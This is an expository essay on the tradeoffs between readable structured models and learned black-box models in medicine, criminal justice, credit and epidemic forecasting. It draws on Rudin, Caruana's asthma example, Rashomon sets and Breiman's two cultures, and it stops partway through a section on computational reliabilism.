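# Readable Structured Models and Learned Models for Predictions Where Errors Are Dangerous

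## Structured models, learned models and predictions outside the data

A predictive model is a rule for using known facts to predict something unknown. For example, it might estimate a patient's risk of death from age and blood pressure, or next month's infections from this month's. People can write the rule themselves, choosing its form and giving each number in it a meaning, or they can have a computer adjust a very flexible mathematical function until its output matches past data. Both kinds of model contain assumptions, and predictions depend on them most when conditions are new.

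The choice between a readable structured model and a learned model matters most where an unnoticed error can hurt someone. A viewer recognises a bad film recommendation by the end of the film and has lost only an evening. But a pneumonia patient whose risk is rated too low may be sent home when she needs a hospital bed, and nothing about the rating will look odd to her doctor. Errors in loan decisions, flood warnings and epidemic forecasts can also go unnoticed and hurt people.

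### Three small examples

A structured model is one whose form and parameters people write down, with a stated meaning for each. Doctors use one called CURB-65 for adults who arrive at hospital with pneumonia. It gives one point for each of these:

- mental confusion
- blood urea above 7 mmol/l
- 30 or more breaths a minute
- systolic blood pressure below 90 mm Hg, or diastolic pressure of 60 or below
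- age 65 or over

Among the patients whose records were used to build the score, under 1% of those with no points died within 30 days, compared with about 40% of those with four. A doctor can see the score's assumptions, though she may think them crude. Confusion adds as many points as being 65 or older, and a patient of 64 gets no points for age, the same as a patient of 20.

A learned model is a flexible function, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees, whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting data. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on past cases. *The use of machine learning based models* (Lythgoe, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven papers that apply machine learning to pneumonia. In one of them, researchers fitted a network to the chest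 X-rays of 1,966 patients and tested it on 302 others. Its AUROC, a common measure of ranking, was 0.79. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. CURB-65 reached 0.76 in the same study, and the margins of error largely overlap, so the two ranked patients about equally well. But no weight in the network stands for confusion, age or any other named factor.

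A hybrid model joins written structure with learned parts. (The term also covers a written model that people produce with a learned model's help.) Epidemiologists have long used the SIR equations, which sort a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) and state how fast people move from one group to the next. In spring 2020 Dandekar and Barbastathis wanted to add the effect of quarantine. Its strength, they wrote in *Neural Network aided quarantine control model estimation of global Covid-19 spread* (2020), "does not follow from first principles", so they let a small neural network supply it. In the form that *Modeling pandemics* (2025) gives, the number of infected people then changes as

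$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma\,[1 + q(t)]\,I$$

where β is the rate at which the disease passes on, γ the rate at which people recover, and q(t) the network's output, which depends on 64 weights tuned to the case data. Everything in the equation has a meaning except the inside of q. A later account of the same approach, *A machine learning aided global diagnostic and comparative tool* (2020), contains both an admission that a neural network's workings are difficult to interpret and a claim that the model as a whole is interpretable. Both can be true, because there is more than one thing to read in a model.

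### What it takes to read a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished several properties that people had grouped together as "interpretability". A model has simulatability if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that can be explained in words. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the fitting procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will converge to a single solution. CURB-65 does well on all of these. The quarantine model is impractical to solve by hand, but β and γ have plain meanings, and a reader can at least plot q week by week and check whether it resembles the actual lockdown.

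None of this is inherent to a family of models. Lipton pointed out that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so "structured" and "learned" are the ends of a scale. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under Lipton's headings, and it limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can follow them.

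*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so any model that a person can work by hand also has meaningful parts and a transparent procedure. Real models don't seem to fit this so neatly. A bank could publish a five-line formula with inputs called X1 to X5, and a customer could compute her own result without learning what any of it meant. Even a clearly labeled part can mislead. Lipton noted that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

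When people can't read a model directly, they often make do with a post-hoc explanation, a separate, simpler account of the model's output made after fitting. The explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model works.

### One case count, several futures

Suppose a health office counts 100 cases of a new disease, and the count then doubles every week. The simplest curve through such data is the exponential, N(t) = 100 × 2^t, with t in weeks. Its central assumption, as *COVID-19 Regional Waves and Spread Risk Assessment* (2022) puts it, is that each case contributes the same amount of growth however many cases there already are. That cannot last, because the disease runs out of people to infect. *Predicting the ultimate outcome of the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy* (2020) shows how a limit of this kind turns the exponential into a logistic curve, on which growth slows as the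 count nears a ceiling K:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/100 - 1)\,2^{-t}}$$

| Week | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 399 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,598 | 1,576 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 25,000 | 20,400 |
| 12 | 409,600 | 290,600 | 80,400 |

At week 4 the forecasts in the outer columns differ by only 24 cases, but by week 12 one is five times the other. The early data cannot distinguish between the forecasts in the table, because chance alone scatters a count of that size by about 40 (the square root of 1,600, if cases arise independently), and late or missed tests add more scatter. The office could still rule out a ceiling of 10,000, which would already have held the count to about 1,390 at week 4.

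The forecaster's choice between no ceiling and a ceiling of 100,000 depends mostly on her prior, meaning what she treats as more or less likely before seeing the data. If she starts with even odds and then counts exactly 1,600 cases in week 4, the odds move only to about 54 to 46, so her forecast for week 12 still depends almost entirely on her prior. Knowing that the town has 100,000 inhabitants would settle the matter, but she could not learn that from the case counts.

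A learned model fitted to the same weeks must also continue the curve. Predicting outside the range of the data, such as week 12 from weeks 0 to 4, is called extrapolation. The model's architecture and training method favour some continuations over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is its inductive bias, and it acts as a prior even though nobody wrote one into the model. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under idealised conditions, the continuation approaches a straight line for one simple and common kind of network.

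Forecasters in Italy faced this choice of curves in March 2020. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) reports that the early counts in Lombardy looked exponential and that logistic fits from the first week of March were unstable. Later fits were steadier but still predicted the following days poorly.

Having the right equations does not remove the problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic with the SIR equations and tried to recover its parameters, β and D, from the early infections alone. D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. For example, infections that double every week grow at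 a rate of about 0.099 a day, which fits both an infectious period of 5 days with β at 0.299 and one of 20 days with β at 0.149. Under the SIR equations, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. The paper shows two fits that are identical on the observed data but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which fit the procedure returned depended on the starting value of D.

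Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, had the same difficulty with Spain's case counts up to 29 March 2020. They added confinement to the SIR equations and stated their priors explicitly. For example, they gave the transmission rate a uniform prior between 0 and 1 per day, because no country had reported cases doubling faster than once a day. The model fitted the past well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, with a 26% chance that the lockdown would stop the spread. The range stayed wide even when they used artificial data with no noise. Spain's cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome cannot show whether 26% was a good estimate.

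That model contains a rate at which people enter confinement, so a reader can change the rate to predict the effect of a stricter lockdown. Models that predict the effects of actions are called world models. A logistic curve has no term for lockdown. Castro and colleagues observed that it also cannot represent an epidemic that lockdown slows but does not stop, because every logistic curve eventually flattens, whatever data it is fitted to.

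Hybrid models also make errors outside their training data. *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations* (2026) shows two fits of a quarantine model nearly identical to Dandekar and Barbastathis's, and their errors differ both on the training data and beyond it.

### How an error stays hidden

Engineers usually check a learned model with a held-out test, in which they set aside a random portion of the data before fitting and measure the model's error on it afterwards. Because the choice is random, the held-out cases resemble the rest, so a good result carries over to future cases only while conditions stay the same. Any of the curves in the table would pass such a test on the first four weeks. A difference in conditions between fitting and use is called a distribution shift.

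To measure how much a held-out test can miss, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Each score used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants, and all were fitted to mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. The scores were about equally accurate on held-out British participants, which makes them a Rashomon set, a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy. Their accuracy varied far more widely on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and was barely related to their accuracy on British participants (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). The scores were plain weighted sums, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

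A model can also keep ranking cases correctly when its probabilities become inaccurate. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk of death die. Halving every stated risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors would send home patients who should have stayed. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* reviews a network, developed on the X-rays of 7,105 patients, that beat CURB-65 on patients from a later period, but its stated risks did not match the actual deaths in outside groups. Proper scores penalise such errors because a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and an outcome recorded as 0 or 1, where lower is better. If the true risk is 10%, the average score is 0.09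 for a stated risk of 10% and 0.0925 for a stated risk of 5%.

Every forecast beyond the data therefore rests on an assumption that the data did not supply, so it matters who can see that assumption and who notices when it is wrong. The health office can notice quickly because it gets weekly counts. By week 8 the outer curves are 5,200 cases apart, and the next count will show that at least one of them is wrong. Engineers who design a dam for a once-in-a-century flood have no weekly counts to check their forecast against.

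People who work on these questions tend towards one of three positions. Some want models whose assumptions can be read, so that a doctor or an engineer can object to a bad assumption before it causes harm. Others trust tests, because they think a hard enough trial under new conditions will expose a bad assumption even if no one can read it. A third group would combine structured and learned models, writing down what people know about a mechanism and learning the rest from data.

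## The case for models whose assumptions can be read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants doctors, judges and lenders to be able to read the models they rely on. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) criticised the common practice of building a black box and then adding a post-hoc explanation. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. She thinks builders should aim for a readable model from the start when an error can seriously harm someone.

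One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict new arrests. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS produced a much shorter alternative from records in Broward County, Florida. The alternative predicts an arrest within two years for people in any of these groups, and no arrest for everyone else:

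- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- people of any age with more than three earlier offences

On the Broward County data, the short list of rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. With the list, a 19-year-old defendant can see that being male counts against him, and his lawyer can challenge that.

Nobody wrote these rules by hand. People chose the form, a short list of if-then rules, and CORELS searched for the list f with the lowest value of

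$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where n is the number of past cases and size(f) is the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the share of mistakes by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Rudin's readable models therefore sit between a score like CURB-65 and a neural network. The data determine their contents, but each part has a plain meaning.

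### What an explanation can miss

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match its model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and wouldn't need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using variables the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks the formula did not justify that accusation. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can approximate a score that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations, but this is hard to settle because the model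 is secret.

Other explanations contain too little information to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. In Rudin's example, the maps for a photograph of a dog look nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

The argument about perfect explanations shows only that explanations are imperfect, and an imperfect explanation can still expose a serious error. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had picked up the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine, not anything about the lungs. She grants that a post-hoc explanation would also have revealed this.

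Rudin's argument about data entry is easier to check. In her slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, she counts 137 facts that someone enters by hand for each COMPAS score. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. For a score with five inputs, it is about 5%. The slides cite Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If the score had come from a short public formula, he could have recalculated it himself.

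Missing variables are also easier to notice in a readable model. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and courts expect the judge to consider that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score already includes the crime's seriousness will give it too little weight. Seeing the list of inputs would show the judge that it still needs to be added.

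These are partly arguments against long questionnaires and secrecy. People would make as few typing errors with a five-input neural network as with a five-line score. Rudin notes that COMPAS would be a readable model if its owner published it, because experts designed it from surveys. Publishing it would therefore answer several of her complaints without anyone having to replace it. The case against models that stay unreadable after publication rests more on the pneumonia example.

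### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Another program in the comparison produced if-then rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death.

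The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But the predictions were meant to help decide, before admission, who needed a hospital bed. Doctors who followed a model with this pattern would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

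The researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern, having fitted them to the same kind of records. They could have repaired it, for example by removing the asthma variable and refitting the networks, but they gave up on the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received prompt treatment, which might lead a network to rate them as low-risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. The regression model also gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk, but anyone could find that weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

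Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. About 11% of the patients had died. They fitted an additive model, which has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here p is the predicted probability of death, x_j is a fact about the patient, such as age, and f_j is a curve showing how much each value of that fact adds to the risk score. The last sum covers pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. A program fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining error. The program kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model consists of 56 graphs and a constant, β₀.

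To read the model, a doctor looks up the patient's value on each graph and adds the results. A total score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. The age curve contributes about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86. If β₀ is −2.2 and every other term is zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a patient under 50 and 14% for one aged 86.

The asthma graph showed the old pattern, a negative contribution for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues say an editor can remove this pattern by deleting the graph or by using medical knowledge to redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose asthma contributed −0.3 for a patient whose score would otherwise be −2.2. Her predicted risk would be 7.6% before the edit, 10% after a deletion, and 13% if the editor changed the contribution to +0.3. Every graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions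 up or down.

The graphs revealed other problems too. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early or aggressive treatment was the reason. A flat stretch in the heart-rate graph led them to find that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, the rule program of the 1990s produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the researchers now believe that the neural network had learned both patterns. So a person can read every line of one model and still not learn what another model fitted to the same data contains. Rudin's advice to use the readable model itself avoids this problem, because people then inspect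 the model that makes the predictions.

An ordinary held-out test would not have caught the asthma error. The held-out patients with asthma had gone to intensive care too, so the model's predictions for them would have looked accurate, and the corrected model might well have scored worse. As Caruana (2022) points out, the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual treatment. A doctor deciding whether to give that treatment needs to know how patients would fare without it, and these records contain little about asthma patients who did not receive it. The corrected value had to come from medical knowledge, so it works as a prior.

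The order of the steps also matters. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model describes correlations, and that adding or removing a variable and refitting would change the graphs of related variables. An analyst who dropped asthma from the data before fitting might find part of asthma's false benefit in the graph for chronic lung disease. A graph of a harmful pattern also helps only if someone recognises the harm, and experiments have tested whether readers do ("Whether people find errors in assumptions they can see").

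### Why a simple model may fit as well

On the pneumonia data, the additive model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable models that Caruana and colleagues tried. Rudin expects this to be common because of the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well. If that set is large, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the argument precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L̂(f) be the error of model f on the training data. If f̂ is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set is

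$$\hat{R}(F,\theta) = \{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

where θ is the extra error that the analyst is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to this set.

A calculation from the paper shows why the ratio matters. In its example, 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly as good as the best, and 526 of the 100,000 are also simple and scattered at random among the rest. The chance that none of the simple models is a good one is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the complex models were good, it would take 5,156 simple ones to make that chance similarly low.

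Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. They therefore also prove that a large Rashomon set contains many simple models under two more realistic conditions. A small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its measured error, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which holds for some pairs of model classes (step functions can approximate smooth curves, for example). But they concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify.

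The researchers also looked for the effect in 38 public data sets. They compared five methods, from logistic regression to large sets of decision trees, and estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling trees seven levels deep. Even the largest ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, because there are so many possible trees. Where the ratio was large, the methods performed within about five percentage points of one another, and their performance carried over to new data. But the methods sometimes performed similarly when the measured ratio was small, so similar performance does not reliably indicate a large ratio.

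This suggests an easy check, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats as a rule of thumb. An analyst runs several standard methods, and if they perform about equally well, a search for a readable model is likely to be worthwhile. But the experiments set a generous tolerance, θ, of five percentage points. A model could make five more mistakes per hundred patients than the best one and still count as nearly as good, and most hospitals would care about that difference.

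As for why so many models should fit equally well, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, think the cause is noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, and no model can predict which of them will recover. The argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Take a model that is wrong in 10% of cases, so that the variance of its error on a single case is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong in 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19.
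2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts see the gap when they test on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one. The paper proves this for decision trees under stated assumptions and observes it in 19 data sets.

The third step depends on what analysts do, and an analyst with a flexible method and plenty of data may have no reason to simplify. The premise about noise fits medicine, lending and criminal justice well, because even a perfect record of someone's past would leave much of their future unpredictable, but it does not hold everywhere. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) finds a large Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models perform about equally well, in most real tabular data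 sets, but notes that it is easy to construct cases where the set of such models is extremely small.

Random noise also differs from the asthma problem. Intensive care shifted asthma patients' outcomes in one direction, and the rule program, logistic regression and the additive model all reproduced that shift. Choosing among equally accurate models would not have helped unless someone already knew what to look for.

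The theorems also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which wasn't true when D'Amour and colleagues tested their eye-pressure scores on non-British participants. A large Rashomon set gives people a choice of readable models for familiar conditions, but it doesn't show which of them will still work when conditions change.

### Accuracy on familiar data

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure and missed payments. She cites her work on electrical failures in New York, where the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of method, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data and then fit better models.

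The credit-scoring company FICO provided another test in 2018, when it released the credit histories of about 10,000 loan applicants and asked competitors to build a black box that predicted default, then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, in which ten small scores feed into a final one. The table compares the model's results, as given in Rudin's slides, with those that Caruana and colleagues reported for their additive model on pneumonia and hospital readmission.

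| Task and measure | Logistic regression | Readable additive model | Best less readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, AUROC | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 (LogitBoost) |
| Readmission within 30 days, AUROC | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 (LogitBoost) |
| Credit default, AUROC | – | 0.806 | 0.80 (neural network) |
| Credit default, accuracy | – | 73.8% | about 73% (boosted trees) |

LogitBoost and boosted trees both combine many small models, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it.

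The credit result is best read as a tie. An accuracy of 73% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases, and about one point with 2,000 test cases. Rudin's team also produced the figures for both the readable and black-box models, and the two best black-box results come from different models. A tie is still enough for her argument, which only requires the readable model to be no worse. FICO gave the team its Recognition Prize. The first prize went to an IBM model that uses six questions. It reached 71.8% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.62, so a very short model can lose much of its ability to rank applicants.

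The medical comparisons support a narrower claim than Rudin's. She states in her slides that most methods, including models with very few terms, are equally accurate on tables of data. On readmission, though, logistic regression scored about 0.03 lower than the additive model and LogitBoost. In 100 pairs of patients, each with one who returned to hospital and one who didn't, it would put about three more pairs in the wrong order. On one of the 1990s pneumonia data sets, the gap between logistic regression and the neural network was three times as large. Caruana and colleagues, who favour readable models, write that older readable models are often significantly less accurate, and they present the additive model as a way to narrow the gap.

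That improvement came partly from letting the data shape the curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided age and other measurements into bands by hand. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUROC on pneumonia fell by about 0.01. Their comparison leaves out neural networks. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, which would put its AUROC at about 0.86, level with the additive model or slightly ahead.

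The readmission model started from 3,956 facts about each patient and has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study in full. In Lipton's terms, it is decomposable, because each term can be understood on its own, but not simulatable, because nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by their effect on a particular patient and reading the top few. A doctor can then see why that patient's risk is high, but a harmful pattern could remain in a graph that nobody checks.

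The studies that compared X-ray networks with CURB-65 do not isolate the effect of readability, because the networks used images and CURB-65 uses a few bedside and blood measurements.

Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for important decisions to report how accurate a readable alternative is, which would produce better evidence. A stricter version would forbid the black box if the alternative performed as well. Both would cost money, since readable models often require difficult computation and expert knowledge of the field. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before an optimisation program helped him finish it. She considers the expense small compared with the damage a flawed model can do in a court or hospital.

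### Images, language and weather

The claim is weakest where single inputs have little meaning. A radiologist learns nothing from one pixel, so a short formula in pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in image recognition, and she proposes changing what they compute. A prototype network picks out typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by adding up its similarities to those parts. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

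A reader can see which parts a prototype network matched, and these matches determine its answer. But the network's measure of similarity is learned, so the reader may not know why it scored two heads as similar. Rudin defines readability separately for each field, which is sensible for practical work but makes her general claim harder to refute. If a neural network with a readable last step counts as a readable model, far fewer tasks can serve as counterexamples.

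The argument from noise is also weaker for images. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a husky, so the labels contain less noise and a flexible model is less likely to lose its accuracy advantage over a simple one. Semenova and colleagues caution that the decision trees they used to measure Rashomon sets may be unsuitable for image data.

Language presents a similar difficulty, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. In global weather forecasting, temperature, wind and pressure all have plain meanings, but a forecast has to combine far too many measurements for a points score to handle. The readable alternative to a learned weather model is a set of physical equations ("Physics-based and learned forecasts of record-breaking weather"). The comparisons on loans and hospital records don't show how accurate a readable model would be for language or weather.

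Rudin restated her position in April 2026, in a keynote to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports that she still sees no justification for choosing a black box by default in fields with uncertain outcomes when a readable model performs just as well. She attributed the belief that readable models perform worse to old algorithms, which had not found the best ones. She also described a widely used network that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around that signal. According to INFORMS, the simpler model performed "nearly as well", so the team lost some accuracy but knew where the risk signal lay.

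She has more recently proposed that programs return the whole set of good models instead of a single model. Her group has built a system that does this for decision trees and lets users filter the trees by their own requirements. With the pneumonia records, a doctor who already had reason to suspect that the data were misleading about asthma could ask for only those trees in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk.

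## The case for trusting tests over readable assumptions

People who disagree with Rudin accept that a doctor can read a short score, but they doubt that reading it is a good way to check whether it is right. A doctor can see how much a pneumonia score adds for age, but she needs the outcomes of later patients to learn whether that amount is correct.

### Breiman's two cultures

Before joining the statistics department at Berkeley, Leo Breiman worked for 13 years as a consultant on problems such as predicting ozone levels in Los Angeles. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures in his field. He estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming what kind of process had produced their data, for example that a salary is a weighted sum of facts about a person, plus random noise. They then estimated the weights and checked the fit. The other 2%, along with many computer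 scientists, treated that process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well on cases that hadn't been used to fit it.

Breiman's argument for the smaller culture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When people draw conclusions from a fitted model, the conclusions are about the model's mechanism. They hold for nature only if the model imitates nature well.
2. Standard checks of fit often pass models that imitate nature badly.
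3. Accuracy on new cases measures the imitation directly.
4. Therefore people should look for accuracy on new cases first, and only then try to learn how nature works from the model.

Breiman tried the standard checks on simulated data with seven inputs, bending the relationship away from a straight line by controlled amounts. The checks did not reject a straight-line model until the bend was extreme. He also recalled a study of university salaries that included gender and 25 facts about academic performance. Gender had a statistically significant weight, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman thought the analysts had focused too much on the model and too little on the problem.

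Breiman named the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. There are 142,506 ways to choose five inputs from 30 for a linear formula, and many of the resulting formulas usually have almost the same error as the best. He sketched three that might lie within 1% of one another. Only one input appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. Rudin sees this abundance as a source of readable models, but Breiman saw it as a warning that a readable formula may be only one of many equally good accounts of the data.

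He also thought that more readable models are usually less accurate. On ten data sets, he compared single decision trees with random forests, in which many trees vote on each case. He graded the trees A+ for readability and the forests F, but the forests made fewer mistakes on all ten. On a letter-recognition data set, the error rate was 3.4% for the forest and 12.4% for the tree. On a diabetes data set, the forest's rate was 24.2% and the tree's was 25.3%.

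But some readable models are better than a single tree. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac (now FICO) described a scorecard with 27 characteristics of each borrower and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a shorter scorecard on the original test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. Only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant, so an analyst who followed the textbook would have thrown most of them out. Hoadley's scorecard supports both Rudin's view of accuracy and Breiman's view of testing.

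### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

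Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

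London argues that careful trials can show that something works even when nobody knows why. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a good explanation offers little assurance, and that a less accurate model leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests. He concludes that a general rule in favour of simple models would be a "lethal prejudice", and that regulators should instead limit each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate.

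He applies this to the asthma example, where he agrees with Caruana that the pneumonia network was right about usual care and would have misled doctors only if they had used it for a different question. He adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care, though few asthma patients went without it.

The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, whereas a held-out test compares predictions with past outcomes, and nobody's treatment depends on the predictions. To match a drug trial, researchers would have to let the model guide the care of some patients and compare their outcomes with those of patients treated without it. London asks for prospective trials of this kind before doctors use a model.

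Even a large trial could miss the asthma error. Suppose 10,000 pneumonia patients get usual care and 11% of them die, while another 10,000 get care guided by the uncorrected model. Suppose also that 500 patients in each group have asthma and that the model's advice raises their death rate from 8% to 12%. That would cause 20 extra deaths, but each group would have about 1,100 deaths, and the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of about 44 from chance alone. If the researchers compared only the asthma patients, the 20 extra deaths would be about twice the standard deviation for that comparison, but they would first have to think of checking asthma. Someone who spots the problem in the asthma graph can correct it before any patient is at risk.

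*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. If no human could know them all, the process is essentially opaque. Most scientific computing is opaque in this stronger sense, because it involves far more steps than anyone could check.

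In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can still be justified in believing their simulations. They rely on a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, gave the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. People can benefit from the machine's reliability without looking inside it.

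Their version, computational reliabilism, starts from the premise that a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. They add that people can establish a simulation's reliability without following its steps. It follows that people can be justified in believing the output of a computation that no one can follow. Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence for reliability:

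- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result
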